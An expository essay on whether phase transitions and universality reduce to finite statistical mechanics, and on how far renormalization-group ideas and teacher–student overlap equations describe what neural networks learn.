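A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose N spins are so strongly coupled that they all point up or all point down. Let x be the strength of an external field's pull on one spin, divided by kT. The two arrangements have weights e^(Nx) and e^(−Nx), so the average spin is tanh(Nx). At x = 0.01, the average is 0.10 for ten spins and 0.76 for a hundred. For a thousand, it differs from 1 by four parts in a billion.

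In the limit of infinitely many spins, the average jumps from −1 to +1 as x passes through zero. With 10²² spins it changes smoothly, but it goes from −0.99 to +0.99 while x changes by about 5 × 10⁻²², which no experimenter could tell from a jump.

The free energy per spin, in units of kT, behaves similarly. Its limit is −|x|, which has a kink at zero. For finite N it has no kink, but it differs from the limit by at most (ln 2)/N, which is 0.07 for ten spins and 0.0007 for a thousand.

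### Real discontinuities or a convenient limit?

In 2005 Batterman wrote that phase transitions are real physical discontinuities and that thermodynamics is right to represent them as singularities. If so, finite statistical mechanics could not fully describe boiling water, because its functions are all smooth. Butterfield notes in *Less is Different* (2011) that Batterman, in a later paper, said he had spoken "rather sloppily" and that it was better to think of a qualitative change at a given scale. But in the same later paper Batterman held that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle". He accepts that the water in a kettle consists of finitely many molecules, so the dispute is mostly about whether a finite theory can explain what the infinite one explains.

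Batterman had argued that some explanations need concepts from a less fundamental theory, as when we explain a rainbow with rays although light is a wave. Belot (2003), in *Whose Devil?*, made the early objection that in Batterman's examples, the mathematics of the less fundamental theory can be defined within that of the more fundamental one. A physicist could then treat a ray as a construction within wave theory, and use it without supposing that light contains rays. Batterman (2004), in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil? Which Details?"*, maintained that fundamental theories sometimes cannot explain phenomena adequately without help from retired ones, which he calls "theories emeritus".

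Belot's objection still allows the older theory to give physicists a reason to pick out rays from the countless quantities they could define within wave theory. But it undermines the idea that the older theory describes something physical that wave theory omits.

Butterfield argues that reduction and emergence are compatible. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with, for example, that of a system's parts. We can deduce such behaviour by taking the infinite limit, but a weaker version already appears in finite systems, and he holds that only this version is physically real. In his view, physicists are still justified in using the infinite model because it is convenient and its predictions are accurate enough.

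This still seems mysterious if a quantity has one value for every finite system and a different value for the infinite one. In the spin example, we could record 1 if the free energy has a kink and 0 if it doesn't. We get 0 for every finite N and 1 for the infinite system, so increasing N brings us no closer to the infinite-system value. Butterfield answers by looking at other quantities. The average spin at x = 0.01, for example, gets steadily closer to its infinite-system value as N grows, and experimenters measure quantities of this kind. Palacios similarly describes the thermodynamic limit as a controllable approximation to the behaviour of finite systems.

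Butterfield also gives examples in which details drop out without any singularity. One is Poincaré's roulette wheel, which has alternating red and black sectors of equal size. Suppose the ball's final position is skewed, with a probability density that rises steadily from zero at one point on the rim to a maximum just before the same point. If there is one red sector followed by one black, the probability of red is 0.25. With 18 of each it is 0.486, and with 100 of each it is 0.4975. As the sectors get narrower, the probability approaches ½ for any reasonably smooth skew. The croupier's habits therefore stop mattering, and explaining this doesn't require an infinitely divided wheel.

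John Norton suggests in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* that both sides are right because they compare different levels. Those who claim reduction are relating thermodynamics to statistical mechanics, while those who claim emergence are relating systems with few components to systems with many. Statistical mechanics gives the curve for both ten coupled spins and 10²², although only the larger system shows anything like a jump.

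Menon and Callender concede that "phase transition" may be a new concept, with no exact counterpart in finite statistical mechanics. In that theory, ice melting at 273 kelvin differs only in degree from ice warming past 260 kelvin, because the same quantities change in both cases, but much faster during melting. Menon and Callender don't think the lack of an exact counterpart prevents reduction, provided the finite theory can explain why the new concept works so well.

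They compare it with the rule that doubling a system doubles its energy. The rule is exact only for infinite systems, because particles at the surface have fewer neighbours. In a cube ten atoms wide, 49% of the atoms are on the surface, but in a cube ten million atoms wide, fewer than one in a million are. This calculation explains why the rule works so well for large finite systems, so its success is not mysterious.

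Some systems don't have a thermodynamic limit. Menon and Callender mention collections of stars, whose gravity acts over any distance, and clusters of sodium atoms that change from solid-like to liquid-like. Physicists have proposed definitions of phase transitions that cover these cases. One defines a *first-order* transition, the abrupt kind that includes ordinary boiling, as a range of energies over which adding energy to an isolated system lowers its temperature. A finite system can meet this definition exactly, so the infinite limit isn't necessary for every case that physicists want to call a phase transition.

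### The flow near a fixed point

Batterman's reply in 2011 concerned classes of systems rather than single ones. As Menon and Callender present it, we might show that a large finite magnet comes very close to a fixed point under renormalization, but this doesn't explain why that matters. To connect the fixed point with universality, we need the flow around it, where many different systems converge. The fixed point necessarily has an infinite correlation length. Batterman therefore holds that we understand real systems near their critical points through a structure that exists only in the infinite theory.

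This accurately describes how physicists calculate critical exponents, but it is less clear that it rules out reduction. In the Migdal–Kadanoff approximation, the fixed point is K = 0.305, the solution of an equation, and each step multiplies small distances from it by 1.68. A magnet 1,024 spins wide allows ten such steps. If its coupling starts 0.0001 away from the fixed point, it is only about 0.018 away after all ten. The magnet therefore looks almost the same at every scale it has, and its irrelevant details have had ten steps to fade. We used the fixed point to calculate 1.68, but we didn't have to assume that any magnet is actually at it.

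Menon and Callender similarly regard infinite systems as a central tool of renormalization theory and think this is compatible with an explanatory reduction. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* uses finite-size scaling, the study of how critical behaviour changes with sample size, to describe phase transitions as "incipient singularities" in large finite systems. For example, the peak in a finite two-dimensional Ising magnet's response to a small external field is finite, and doubling the width of a large magnet makes the peak about 3.4 times as high. This factor follows from the critical exponents, so we can check some consequences of universality on finite samples.

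### Where does scale invariance come from?

Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, accepts that renormalization gives the best explanation of universality, but argues that we can explain why renormalization works in terms of microscopic physics. He thinks earlier defenders of reduction paid too little attention to the assumption of *scale invariance*, that a system at its critical point looks statistically the same at every magnification. Perfect scale invariance requires an infinite system, so real systems are scale invariant only over a limited range of lengths, which Franklin calls *effective* scale invariance.

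Franklin borrows Norton's distinction between an approximation, which describes the real system inexactly, and an idealization, which describes a different system. He treats the infinite correlation length as an approximation. If it instead described a different, infinite system, that system's properties might have no explanation in terms of molecules.

Scale invariance is already present in the power laws that define critical exponents. If a quantity grows as the square of distance, quadrupling the distance multiplies it by 16, whether the distance goes from 0.5 to 2, from 5 to 20 or from 50 to 200. An exponential lacks this property, since e raised to the distance grows by a factor of 4.5 between 0.5 and 2 but by a factor of more than three million between 5 and 20.

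Franklin explains a fluid's scale invariance at the critical point by two conditions. The latent heat, the energy needed to turn liquid into vapour, falls to zero. The compressibility diverges, so a tiny change in pressure produces a huge change in volume. Nothing then stops a bubble of vapour from growing, and bubbles of every size appear. They scatter visible light, which is why some transparent fluids turn milky at the critical point. Both conditions matter, because in ordinary boiling the compressibility also diverges but the latent heat does not vanish, and there is no scale invariance.

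In a magnet, patches of reversed spins correspond to the bubbles. Well below the critical temperature, a large patch requires too much energy to survive. At the critical temperature, patches can be as large as the magnet. Franklin allows the mechanism to differ between the two materials, as long as each mechanism makes the details specific to its material irrelevant.

The argument is qualitative, as Franklin admits, and the bubble models he cites don't reach the critical point. Latent heat and compressibility are also macro-variables, so a complete bottom-up explanation would have to derive their behaviour from the molecules. Scale invariance alone doesn't determine the exponents, since two-dimensional and three-dimensional Ising magnets both have it but their exponents differ. Finding the exponents still requires renormalization, which Franklin doesn't propose to replace.

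Franklin's argument covers only the field-theoretic version of renormalization, which he prefers to Kadanoff's real-space version with blocks of spins. There, a physicist starts with energy terms that a whole class of materials shares, adds terms for the peculiarities of one material, and shows that the added terms fade. The shared terms contain the dimension and symmetry, and Franklin assumes that we can reduce these too. So Batterman's complaint that the starting formula already leaves out the molecules still matters. A full reduction would have to derive that formula for real fluids.

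In *A Middle Way*, which appeared two years after Franklin's paper, Batterman still describes renormalization and related methods as "not bottom-up derivational explanations". Franklin and Robertson (2022) review the book in *Autonomy and Varieties of Reduction* and find the phrase ambiguous. It could mean that nothing at the micro-level explains why renormalization works, or only that renormalization is a macro-level explanation. Their own proposal contradicts only the first reading.

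They also consider whether they have just replaced the original puzzle with the question of why fluids and magnets both become scale-invariant. They answer that scale invariance is common enough that this isn't a striking coincidence. The coincidence is also smaller than it looks because experimenters set the temperature and pressure to values at which it happens. Far from their critical points, neither material is scale-invariant over a wide range of lengths.

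### Autonomy and reduction as separate questions

Woodward (2023), in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, argues that whether a theory is autonomous has little to do with whether it is reducible. He calls a theory autonomous to the extent that it can explain its own phenomena without information from another theory. If every psychological property were identical to some neurobiological property, psychologists would still need nothing from neurobiology, because their own laws would already contain the same information. Psychology would then be autonomous in Woodward's sense, although Fodor would say it had lost its autonomy.

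Multiple realizability doesn't guarantee autonomy either. Woodward imagines that our everyday explanations of behaviour by beliefs and desires hold for human brains only when their wiring and chemistry are exactly right, and for silicon-based Martian brains only under different but equally special conditions. These explanations would be multiply realizable, but we couldn't rely on them without first examining each brain.

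This example poses a difficulty for anyone who equates multiple realizability with universality. Both Batterman and *Renormalization for Philosophers* equate them, and the latter concludes that neither is a problem for Nagelian reduction. Woodward thinks universality is stronger than multiple realizability, because it also requires the macro-level behaviour to survive ordinary changes in each system's micro-details. Batterman's argument does meet this further requirement, because it shows that the behaviour is stable.

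Woodward notes that recent writers have widened "deduction" to include limits, approximations and even macro-level facts about how the parts are arranged. He sees nothing necessarily wrong with this, but he warns reductionists that a derivation that uses macro-level information may not show that the micro-level theory is sufficient alone.

### Structure between the atoms and the whole

Most of the examples in *A Middle Way* (2021) come from materials science, where the systems studied are usually not near a critical point. Batterman claims that the autonomy of theories about such materials depends on the materials' *mesoscale* structure, which is much larger than atoms but much smaller than the whole object.

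One of his examples is a mixture of a conductor and an insulator. Suppose, in a similar case, that half of a thin sheet has a conductivity of 100 and the other half has a conductivity of 1. If the two materials form stripes that run along the current, the sheet's conductivity is 50.5, the plain average. If the stripes run across the current, it is 1.98, because all the current has to pass through the poor conductor. A fine chessboard pattern gives 10. The proportions are the same in all three sheets, so the conductivity also depends on how the materials are arranged, which a plain average leaves out.

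Materials scientists deal with this by studying a *representative volume element*, a piece of the material large enough to contain a typical sample of its structure but small compared with the object. They describe the structure with correlation functions, which they can estimate by throwing darts at random at a picture of it. The share of single darts that hit the good conductor is ½ for every sheet, but pairs of darts also give information about how the conductors are arranged. In the striped sheet, two darts one stripe-width apart both hit the good conductor half the time if the line between them runs along the stripes, and never if it runs across them. Researchers use this information and the two conductivities to calculate or estimate the conductivity of a uniform material that would behave like the mixture, a procedure called *homogenization*.

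The element doesn't have to be infinite. If the current crosses eleven stripes, starting and ending with the good conductor, the conductivity is 2.17, compared with 1.98 in the infinite limit. With 1,001 stripes, the difference is about 0.1%.

Batterman concludes that mesoscale quantities are natural variables and not just convenient ones. Franklin and Robertson agree, and they think his examples defeat two kinds of reductionism: the view that studying the smallest parts is always the best method, and the view that the best explanations are always about those parts. But they think a more sophisticated derivation could include the mesoscale structure. This seems right for the striped sheet. The positions of its atoms determine where the stripes are, and the local law of conduction then gives the result. But a list of atomic positions doesn't indicate that the stripes are the feature to look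 for, and Batterman's methods are valuable mainly because they help find such features.

Woodward considers the objection that if one calculation leads from atoms to stripes and another from stripes to the whole sheet, we could combine them and do without the middle level. He replies that this doesn't explain why researchers keep using it. He suggests that the middle level matters when the organization of the parts affects the whole, so that simple averaging fails. For example, he attributes much of the recession that began in 2007 to the assumption that mortgage defaults in different parts of the United States would be independent. He calls the extension of Batterman's ideas beyond physics speculative.

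### What remains if reduction succeeds

If the reductionists are right on every point, Batterman must give up his claim that no finite, micro-level theory could explain universality, but he can still claim that most micro-details make no further difference once we know the right macro-variables. As Robertson argued, deriving the macro-level theory from the micro-level one doesn't threaten this kind of autonomy and may show where it ends. In Franklin's account of fluids, it ends away from the critical point, where the large bubbles disappear and the differences between materials become important again.

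Autonomy still depends on the question. Someone who knows that the striped sheet has a conductivity of 50.5 can predict the current at any moderate voltage without knowing about the stripes. If she turns the sheet by 90 degrees, that number is wrong by a factor of 25, and she needs either a second conductivity for the new direction or a description of the stripes.

A researcher who wants to describe a neural network with macro-variables therefore has to show that the omitted detail is negligible at the network's actual size, but doesn't have to show that the description is irreducible. An error proportional to 1/N is about 10⁻²² for half a litre of air but about 10⁻³ for a layer of 1,000 neurons, and that error may grow as it passes through later layers.

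## Do the layers of a network renormalize its data?

An image classifier takes in thousands of pixel values and returns one label, so it has to discard most of the detail in the picture. Renormalization also discards detail, with scale playing the role that depth plays in the network. But a renormalization step removes the finest detail first and leaves a description of the same form, whose parameters we can compare with the old ones. Any function that gives many inputs the same output discards detail, so discarding detail is not enough to make a network's layers renormalization steps.

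### The mapping for Boltzmann machines

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) is the best-known attempt to make this resemblance mathematically precise. It concerns *restricted Boltzmann machines*, a kind of network common in early deep learning. Each machine has a layer of visible spins, v, and a layer of hidden spins, h, all either +1 or −1. Weighted links join every visible spin to every hidden one, but no links join spins in the same layer. The weights determine an energy E(v, h), and the probability of an arrangement of spins is proportional to e^(−E).

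Training adjusts the weights until the visible spins, taken alone, have nearly the same probabilities as the data. This is *unsupervised* learning, because the data have no labels. To build a deep network, one trains a machine, uses its hidden spins as data for another machine, and repeats.

Kadanoff's *variational* version of renormalization also couples the original spins to a smaller set of new ones. A physicist starts from the known energy H(v) of the original spins, in units of kT, and chooses a function T(v, h) that describes how the new spins depend on them. The energy H′ of the new spins then follows from

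e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v, h) − H(v)).

The step is exact if e^(T(v, h)), summed over all arrangements h of the new spins, equals 1 for every arrangement v of the old ones. Then e^T is the probability of h given v, so adding the new spins doesn't change the distribution of the old ones.

Mehta and Schwab set T = H − E. The right-hand side becomes the sum of e^(−E) over v, which is proportional to the probability of h in the Boltzmann machine. The physicist's coarse-grained energy is therefore the energy that governs the machine's hidden spins. The condition for exactness becomes Σₕ e^(−E(v, h)) = e^(−H(v)). When it holds, the machine reproduces the probabilities of its data perfectly.

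For example, one hidden spin might have links of weight 1 to two visible spins. Summing over the hidden spin repeats the calculation that removed a spin from the Ising chain at K = 1, so this machine exactly models two spins with a coupling of 0.66. Mehta and Schwab construct a deep network for the whole chain in a similar way. One shortcoming they point out is that its hidden layer has no information about half of the visible spins.

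*Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) calls their paper very influential, but the condition for exactness is easy to meet. Suppose each hidden spin is set by a fair coin flip, whatever the visible spins are. Then e^T is ½ for each of a hidden spin's two values. The two halves add up to 1, so the condition holds even though the hidden spins retain no information about the visible ones. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020) raise this objection in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, using a similar example in which hidden and visible spins are independent. They conclude that the mapping shows only that some aspects of a Boltzmann machine's learning are consistent with renormalization. The condition doesn't involve distance, so it can't ensure that the hidden spins keep large-scale structure and drop the rest.

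Mehta and Schwab's experiment does concern distance. They trained a stack of machines, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins, on samples from a 40 × 40 Ising grid slightly above its critical temperature. The architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours, but after training each hidden spin depended on a compact block of the grid, and the blocks were larger in each successive layer.

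This is weaker evidence than it looks. Mehta and Schwab chose a penalty on large weights that was strong enough to keep the layers from linking all of their spins. A hidden spin with few links can summarize the most if those links go to spins that tend to agree, which in a magnet are neighbours. Other ways of compressing the same data would probably find similar blocks.

### Which details should a layer keep?

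Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that renormalization is a special case of *supervised* learning, which trains on labelled examples, and has little to do with unsupervised learning. Their reason is that renormalization makes sense only after we specify which features interest us. To predict whether Alice will burn her finger on a liquid, for example, we need little besides its temperature and can ignore the positions of its molecules. In physics, large-scale features usually take the place of the label.

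The label on a real image may depend on fine detail instead. Lin and colleagues describe a toy class of images, random patterns whose statistics depend on parameters y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, with a suitable rescaling, multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ alone, and divides y₂ by 4, so three such steps reduce y₂ to 1/64 of its original size. A classifier that has to detect differences in y₀ could safely use this renormalization. But if two kinds of image differ only in y₂, as two fabrics might differ only in their weave, renormalization removes the information needed to tell them apart.

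A good classifier may also discard features in an order unrelated to their size. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, the choice of "cat" or "dog" influences an animal's colouring and posture, which determine a picture. The picture is then shifted, resized and given a random background. They prove that the best possible inference can undo such steps one at a time, starting from the last. It could therefore begin by removing the background, even if the background fills most of the picture.

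The theorem shows that a suitable sequence of functions exists but not whether training finds it, which *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) treats as the more interesting question.

Lin and Tegmark also claimed that Mehta and Schwab's mapping was invalid, because a step can preserve the free energy without preserving the probabilities. For example, a spin whose two states have weights 3 and 1 has the same total weight, and so the same free energy, as a spin with weights 2 and 2, but different probabilities. In *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016), Schwab and Mehta agree but reply that the variational method imposes the stronger condition described above, which the proposed counterexample violates. They admit that their earlier paper wrongly presented the two conditions as equivalent, which may have contributed to the confusion.

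The reply succeeds on this point, but Schwab and Mehta decline to discuss the other claims, so the objection about labels remains unanswered. Their original paper had already set supervised learning aside, noting that what is relevant in classification depends on the problem.

### Tests on Ising data

De Mello Koch and colleagues compared trained machines with actual renormalization. They took 30,000 samples of a 32 × 32 Ising grid near its critical temperature and averaged blocks of 2 × 2 spins, once to get a 16 × 16 grid and again to get 8 × 8. They also trained two stacked machines, with 256 and then 64 hidden spins, on the same samples and measured how strongly each hidden spin correlated with every visible one.

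Block averaging produces a patch of high correlation around each block, and the patches are larger after two steps. The trained machines produced similar patches. To compare their sizes, de Mello Koch and colleagues calculated how closely the correlations at two visible spins match at different distances. The match fell roughly linearly with distance, and by a similar amount for block averaging and the machines, but the machines' values had an offset the researchers couldn't explain. On a 48 × 48 grid, some hidden spins also seemed to correlate with several separate patches.

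The temperatures agreed much less well. The critical temperature in this experiment's units is 2.269. Starting from a 64 × 64 grid, block averaging gave estimated temperatures of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11 after one, two and three steps. In a stack of three machines with inputs at 2 or 2.269, the temperature jumped between the first hidden layer and the next, then stayed the same. With inputs at 2.7, the last layer was cooler than the one before it.

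The mismatch for inputs at temperature 2 is worse than de Mello Koch and colleagues suggest. Renormalization raises the temperature only above the critical point, not at every step as they expect. Below the critical point the coupling grows, as in the Migdal–Kadanoff approximation, so these inputs should have become colder.

De Mello Koch and colleagues also tested a claim about a single trained machine. If one repeatedly computes the hidden spins from the visible ones and then the visible from the hidden, the visible spins appear to approach the critical temperature, whatever temperature they start from. Renormalization instead drives a magnet away from that temperature, and it reduces the number of spins, which this procedure leaves unchanged. The resulting patterns might still match those of a critical magnet, so the team examined two kinds of correlation.

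At the critical point, the correlation between two spins falls as the distance to the power −1/4, and the correlation between local energies falls as the distance to the power −2. Doubling the distance leaves 84% of the spin correlation but only 25% of the energy correlation, so the energy correlation mostly reflects short distances. A machine with 100 visible and 81 hidden spins reproduced the spin exponent closely but gave no stable value for the energy exponent. Genuine Ising samples on a grid of the same size gave the energy exponent to within a few per cent, so the grid's size does not explain the machine's failure. The machine's agreement on the spin exponent is still only modest evidence that it captures large scales, because the large scales on a grid ten spins wide are not much larger than the small ones.

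### A recursion from layer to layer

Networks with random weights have a well-defined flow with depth. Roberts and Yaida, in research with Boris Hanin, calculate the distribution of signals in an untrained network. For fixed activations in one layer, the signals entering the next are Gaussian, because each is a sum of those activations multiplied by independent Gaussian weights. *Marginalizing* over the earlier layer, or averaging over all the activations it could have had, gives the distribution of signals in the next. Repeating this gives the distribution in every layer. They call the result "representation group flow".

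In a network of ReLU neurons with n neurons in each layer, no thresholds, and weights of variance C/n, the mean square signal changes by a factor of C/2 from one layer to the next, because a ReLU neuron sets half of its possible signals to zero. After 50 layers, the mean square has shrunk to 0.5% of its starting value if C is 1.8 and grown 117-fold if C is 2.2. It stays steady only if C is 2, so a designer has to tune C much as an experimenter tunes a magnet's temperature to reach the critical point.

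Such a network also loses distinctions between inputs. Suppose C is 2, the layers are very wide, and two inputs, treated as lists of numbers, are perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. The cosine between their signals is 0.32 after one layer of ReLU neurons, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 with depth.

But this flow doesn't separate fine detail from coarse. In a network where every neuron connects to the whole previous layer, the calculation uses only the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would change none of these numbers. The flow also doesn't depend on labels, so a difference that distinguishes a cat from a dog fades like any other.

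The calculation also gives the size of random differences between networks. With ReLU neurons and C = 2, the relative variance of a layer's mean square activation grows by about 5/n per layer. With 1,000 neurons per layer, it is 0.5% after one layer and about 10% after 20. The signals therefore become less Gaussian with depth, whereas repeated addition makes a distribution more Gaussian, by the central limit theorem.

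Roberts and Yaida extend the calculation to cover training when the ratio of depth to width is small. The calculation still averages over the weights and activations of many possible networks, which is different from one trained network removing details from a picture.

### Recent claims of equivalence

The idea that layers renormalize their inputs has spread to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) reviews such accounts and criticizes them for remaining qualitative analogies.

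In *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, Gong and Xia (2026) make the stronger claim that training a fully connected network is equivalent to renormalization for a certain class of data. As training proceeds, the parameters that describe the last hidden layer's outputs approach the values at a renormalization fixed point.

The theorem assumes that the fixed point exists and that the correlations among the outputs stay invariant through training, in the way the renormalization equations require. The second assumption already contains much of the conclusion, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold in ordinary training, which usually changes how outputs correlate.

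Unlike real images, the data also have no neighbouring coordinates to group into blocks. The probability of an input depends only on the sum of the squares of its coordinates, so no two coordinates are closer to each other than any other two.

In earlier work, Gong and Xia used the one-dimensional Ising chain as data and found that the coupling in the network's output goes to zero. This is poor evidence that a network follows the steps of renormalization, because although zero is the chain's stable fixed point, anything that made the spins independent would also bring the coupling to zero.

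Their flow runs over training time instead of depth. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) also compares renormalization with a later phase of training, but leaves open whether it could play a role there. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) uses renormalization to predict how a network's error falls as the amount of training data grows. Its equations depend explicitly on the scale, so they lack the usual non-Gaussian fixed point. Greenspan and colleagues avoid this dispute by letting the analyst choose the notion of scale. A researcher who says a network "flows" therefore has to state what is changing and what serves as the scale, because we can learn little about depth from a result about training time.

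### Networks with a scale built in

Networks can learn to renormalize when designed to. Zhao, Fogler and You (2025), in *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow*, trained a reversible network to separate a field into parts that share as little information as possible. For a simple one-dimensional model, the network learned the standard rule for removing alternate sites. For a harder two-dimensional model, it located a critical point and estimated the correlation-length exponent.

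Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, are more closely connected to renormalization than ordinary classifiers are. Their designers add noise to training images in small steps until only noise is left, and train a network to reverse the process.

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) explains the connection through an exact form of renormalization that Joseph Polchinski published in 1984. Let V be the interaction energy of a field, in units of kT. Removing the field's short-wavelength fluctuations replaces e^(−V) with its average over Gaussian fluctuations at those wavelengths. Adding Gaussian noise to data averages its probability distribution in the same way. Renormalization is therefore mathematically a noising process, with a different noise schedule for each wavelength.

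Standard diffusion models use one noise schedule for all wavelengths. *A Renormalization-Group Hierarchy of Stochastic Effective Dynamics Learned through Path Integrals* (2026) points out that their intermediate images are therefore not coarse-grained at any definite scale. Fine detail can still vanish first, but only if it has less power in the data than coarse detail. For example, if a fine ripple has a hundredth of the power of a coarse one, noise with a tenth of the coarse ripple's power hides the fine ripple but leaves the coarse one visible.

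*Predictor-Driven Diffusion for Spatiotemporal Generation* (2026) imposes a scale by multiplying each wave in the data by exp(−αk²λ), where k is larger for shorter waves, λ sets the scale and α is a constant. When αλ is 0.1, a wave with k = 1 keeps 90% of its height and a wave with k = 10 keeps less than 0.005%. The method also needs noise, because smoothing alone deletes the short waves, whereas renormalization averages over them and keeps their statistical effect on the long ones.

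*Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows* (2025) derives its noise schedule from renormalization theory and a single function chosen by its designers. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026) also removes fine detail first and tests the method on critical Ising data, but it presents renormalization only as an analogy.

In these diffusion models, a fixed procedure coarse-grains the data before they reach the network. The network learns to put plausible fine detail back, one noise level at a time. The correspondence with renormalization does not constrain how the network's layers do this, or in what order.

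## When do a few numbers describe a whole network?

If a network's behaviour depends on its weights only through a few averages, we can ignore its other details without going through a sequence of scales. The clearest examples are *teacher–student* models, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. In the simplest case, we can predict the whole course of learning from two numbers computed from the student's weights, R and Q.

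### A student with no hidden neurons

The student has N inputs and N weights, w. For an input x it outputs w·x/√N, where w·x is the sum of each weight times its input. The teacher has weights B and gives the correct answer, B·x/√N. Every component of x is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the student trains on each example only once.

The student's error on one example is δ = (B − w)·x/√N. A gradient step on the loss ½δ², with learning rate η, changes w to w + ηδx/√N.

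We define two overlaps, R = w·B/N and Q = w·w/N, and scale the teacher so that B·B/N = 1. R measures how well the student's weights w line up with the teacher's weights B, and Q measures the size of the student's weights. If R and Q both equal 1, the two networks are identical.

A step changes R by ηδ(B·x/√N)/N, which is η/N times the error times the teacher's output. Averaged over inputs, the square of the teacher's output is 1 and the product of the two outputs is R, so the average change in R is η(1 − R)/N. If we measure time as t = (number of examples)/N, this becomes

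dR/dt = η(1 − R).

The change in Q has two parts. One is 2η/N times the error times the student's output, which averages 2η(R − Q)/N. The other comes from squaring the step itself and equals η²δ²(x·x/N)/N. With many inputs x·x/N is very close to 1, and the average of δ² is 1 − 2R + Q. Therefore

dQ/dt = 2η(R − Q) + η²(1 − 2R + Q).

The equations for R and Q are closed because the individual weights no longer appear in them. Tracking the average changes is enough because each example moves R and Q by only about 1/N, and the random parts of these changes mostly cancel, adding up to about 1/√N over a fixed time t.

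The expected loss on a new input is ε = ½(1 − 2R + Q). Combining the two equations gives

dε/dt = −η(2 − η)ε.

At η = 0.5 the loss falls at a rate of 0.75, so at t = 4 it is about 5% (e⁻³) of its starting value. A student with 1,000 weights needs 4,000 examples to get there, whichever weights were wrong at the start. Learning is fastest at η = 1, when each step removes the whole error on the current example. At η = 2 each step reverses the sign of that error, and the loss never falls.

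*Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers* solves similar equations for a linear student with several teachers. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses closed equations for more complicated networks to design training procedures, such as learning-rate schedules. It finds that the equations agree very well with simulations even for moderate N.

The calculation works because the inputs vary equally in every direction. An error of a given size therefore adds the same amount to the loss, and shrinks at the same rate during training, whichever weight it is in. The weights are interchangeable, like the atoms in argon, but only because the data are distributed this way.

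### Inputs with unequal variances

Suppose half of the inputs have variance 1.5 and the other half have variance 0.5. One student has errors only in its weights on the high-variance inputs, and another has errors of the same total size only in its weights on the low-variance inputs. The two students can have the same R and Q, but the first has three times the loss of the second.

We can fix this by weighting each term in R and Q by the variance of its input. The new overlaps determine the loss, but they still don't determine how they themselves will change during training. Two students can have the same overlaps and the same loss but learn at different speeds. If the learning rate is small, the loss from errors on high-variance inputs has fallen to 5% of its original value by the time the loss from errors on low-variance inputs has fallen to 37%.

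Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, show that the rates of change of the weighted overlaps depend on overlaps weighted by the square of the variance, whose rates depend on overlaps weighted by the cube, and so on. The chain ends if there are only d different variances, because we can then write every higher power in terms of lower ones. A complete description therefore needs d sets of overlaps. In the example above d is 2, which amounts to tracking the two halves of the inputs separately.

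If 784 inputs all had different variances, a student with 784 weights would need 784 values of R and 784 of Q, so the macro-description would be twice as long as the list of weights. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) handles correlated inputs by replacing each overlap, a single number, with a density, which is a curve. This makes the description much shorter if the curves are smooth enough to describe with a few points.

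### Adding hidden neurons

In 1995 David Saad and Sara Solla extended the method to networks with a hidden layer. Every student neuron has an overlap with every teacher neuron and with every other student neuron. The signals entering the neurons are sums over many inputs, so they are jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps are their variances and covariances. Any average in the learning rule is therefore a function of the overlaps and the output weights. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) uses the same overlaps for networks with two outputs.

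With four student neurons, four teacher neurons and 784 inputs, 26 changing overlaps replace the student's 3,136 weights. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) found that the equations for the overlaps closely matched a single training run of a network this size. They also proved that, over any fixed length of training, the expected difference is at most a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of inputs. Their proof covers S-shaped activation functions but not ReLU, because it requires the neuron's output to be bounded.

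The overlaps also explain why the loss in these models often plateaus for a long time and then drops sharply. During the plateau, every student neuron has roughly the same overlap with every teacher neuron. The student neurons then *specialize*, each aligning with one teacher neuron. Small differences between the starting overlaps grow exponentially and determine which student neuron aligns with which teacher neuron. The macro-description includes the overlaps, so it captures these differences.

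Goldt and colleagues use the equations to predict how extra neurons affect a student's final loss. Suppose the teacher has two neurons with S-shaped activation functions, and its answers contain a little random noise. If we train only the hidden layer, at a small learning rate, a student with five neurons ends up with about 3.6 times the loss of a student with two. Two neurons are enough to match the teacher, so the other three fit the noise. When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers, the final loss did not rise with the student's size.

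*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) gives a general test for macro-variables like these. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent on randomly drawn examples. As the number of dimensions grows, the average change in the macro-variables and the size of their random scatter must come to depend only on the macro-variables. If some technical conditions also hold, the macro-variables follow a differential equation, which may include a noise term. When the learning rate is small enough, this equation matches the one for following the gradient of the average loss. At a critical scaling of the learning rate, an extra term appears, such as the η² term in the equation for Q.

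A closed macro-description can lead to very different outcomes depending on the starting values of its variables. One example is a small network trained on the XOR problem, in which the correct label depends on whether exactly one of two features is present. Its macro-description has 22 variables. Starting from random weights, the network settles on a poor classifier with probability 29/32, or about 91%. The probability of reaching the best classifier approaches 1 as the hidden layer gets wider.

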